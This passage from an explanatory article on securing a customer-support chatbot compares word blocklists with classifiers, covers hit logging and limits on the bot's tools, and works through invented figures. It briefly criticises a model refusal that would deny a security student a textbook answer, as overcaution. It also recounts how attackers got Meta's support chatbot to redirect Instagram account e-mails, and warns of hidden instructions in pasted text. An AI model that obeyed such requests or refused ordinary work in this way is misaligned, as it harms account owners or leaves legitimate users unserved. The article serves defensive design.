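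The evidence on what happens after a flag is also limited. The refusal rate rose from 4% to 17% on a Llama 3 model and from 0% to 1% on a DeepSeek model. A "jailbreak resistance" score rose slightly on four of the five models, but it counts words such as "exploit" and "bypass" in the prompt and the response, so it doesn't measure whether the answer was harmful.

In one of the paper's examples, an encoded prompt asks a teacher of cryptography to imagine being a hacker and explain how to exploit weaknesses. The model names some general types of attack, such as trying every key, but refuses when it is also given the summary. Muhaimin and Mastorakis count this as an improvement, but the refusal would deny a security student a textbook answer. Sending flagged prompts on for analysis is still better than blocking them all, although this evaluation can't show how well their version works.

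### An owner and a review date for every entry

Lists tend to grow because adding a word is easy and nobody wants responsibility for removing one. To counter this, the operator can record each entry's reason, owner, review date, and the action to take on a hit. An entry made during an incident should expire after, say, two weeks unless its owner renews it. OWASP likewise advises regular reviews to see whether virtual patches can be removed, but notes that many people keep old ones for logging.

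New entries begin in detect-only mode, and the hit record then shows which ones are worth keeping. The most useful count is the number of messages in which an entry was the only match, because removing it would let exactly those messages through. Here are some invented daily figures for four of the support bot's words:

| Entry | Legitimate messages with no other listed word | Misuse with no other listed word |
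|---|---|---|
| password | 900 | 2 |
| shell | 260 | 0 |
| payload | 150 | 1 |
| keylogger | 10 | 3 |

Removing "password" would prevent 900 wrong blocks and let two more misuse requests through. "Keylogger" is the only one of the four with a reasonable case for blocking. An entry for a secret key needs a different rule, since a year without hits may only mean that nobody has been careless with the key. The operator should test the entry with a fake key instead of deleting it.

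The operator can record hits without storing every customer's full message. OWASP recommends storing the rule's identifier, the time, the outcome and a reference number, and warns that logs of blocked traffic can expose passwords and payment data. Staff need some full messages to judge whether hits were justified, so the operator can keep a small random sample, with secrets removed, and delete it after the review.

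The block message should offer a way to reach a person. A button that turns the blocked message into a support ticket saves the customer from writing it again, and each ticket shows the operator a possible wrong block. The customer with a 300-line log benefits most, because she doesn't have to find the word that triggered the block.

Signed-in customers can have looser rules than anonymous visitors because the operator can count blocked attempts on an account and suspend it, whereas a visitor can start again in a new window. Some rules should still apply to signed-in customers, since signing in doesn't prove good intentions and the account may be stolen. A customer who has just changed their password on an unfamiliar device might get the visitor's rules for a day.

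### Limiting what the bot can do

Between April and May 2026, attackers used a Meta support chatbot to take over Instagram accounts. The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* describes how they started a password reset and asked the chatbot to change the e-mail address on the account. The chatbot sent a confirmation code to the attacker's address, then a password reset link.

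Meta put the number of affected accounts at 20,225. The Decoder's *Instagram AI chatbot breach may have affected over to 20,000 accounts* (2026) reports that Meta calls this an upper bound because some of the requests may have come from the real owners. A request filter would have been little help for the same reason. An owner who has lost access to an old e-mail address asks for the same thing as a thief, in the same words, so a blocklist containing "e-mail" would have stopped both.

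In a letter to the authorities, quoted in TechRadar's *Meta reveals over 20,000 Instagram accounts hacked and stolen* (2026), Meta blames a bug in a separate part of the software, which failed to check whether the address in the request matched the one on the account. The Decoder calls the attack a prompt injection at its core, but by Meta's explanation it could have worked without anyone deceiving the model. In either case, a fixed check before the reset would have worked however the attacker phrased the request. Whittaker (2026), in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, reports that the bug affected accounts without two-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity. The Decoder's earlier article reported instead that the attackers had bypassed two-factor authentication.

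David C's general argument for such checks is that a language model doesn't reliably separate instructions from other text, so the operator should assume that somebody will eventually talk it into misusing its tools. The worst case is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to those tools. A filter makes misuse less likely, while removing a tool prevents anyone from misusing it through the bot. He recommends a rule from an online discussion: when a model processes text from somebody, its privileges should drop to that person's.

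OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* describes common ways of breaking this rule. A tool that only needs to read a database may also have permission to change and delete records, or it may use one powerful account for every customer. Programmers can fix both problems without predicting what users will write to the bot.

These limits don't help when the answer itself does the harm. A bot with no tools can still write a fraudulent e-mail, so the operator needs a classifier and the model's own refusals to guard against that.

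### The support bot, redesigned

The operator stops blocking the ten words but keeps them on a detect-only list for three months, mainly because a sudden rise in mentions of "ransomware" may show that customers are worried about a new attack. The blocklist now holds patterns for access keys, the codename of an unreleased product, and a marker string from the standing instructions. It checks both requests and responses, and masks keys before anything reaches the classifier or the log.

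The classifier checks every request. For visitors, it catches 90% of misuse and wrongly blocks 2% of legitimate requests, as before. For signed-in customers, the operator raises the threshold, and the assumed rates fall to 70% of misuse caught and 0.5% of legitimate requests blocked. Suppose signed-in customers send three-quarters of the legitimate requests and 5 of the 20 misuse requests.

| | Misuse stopped | Legitimate requests blocked |
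|---|---|---|
| Signed-in customers | 3.5 of 5 | 37 |
| Visitors | 13.5 of 15 | 50 |
| Redesigned bot in total | 17 of 20 | 87 |
| Original ten-word list | 12 of 20 | 1,996 |

If one in ten blocked customers still needs a ten-minute call, the calls take about an hour and a half a day instead of 33 hours. The operator has to confirm the classifier's rates on its own must-pass and must-block sets, but even if wrong blocks were three times as frequent, there would be about 260 a day, roughly an eighth of the original number.

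For a visitor, the bot can search the public manual. For a signed-in customer, it can also read that customer's own licences and alerts. It can't change an e-mail address, and it can send a password link only to the address already on the account. When a customer pastes in a suspicious e-mail and asks whether it is genuine, the software switches off the account tools while that text is in the conversation, because the e-mail may contain hidden instructions for the bot.

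The customer who asked which PowerShell command resets the password for Shelley's account now gets an answer. The command works only if the customer has administrator rights on her company's network. Windows checks for those rights, which the word list could not do. About three misuse requests a day still get past the classifier, and the model may refuse some of them. If one of these requests is for a link to reset a stranger's password, the system sends the link to the stranger.
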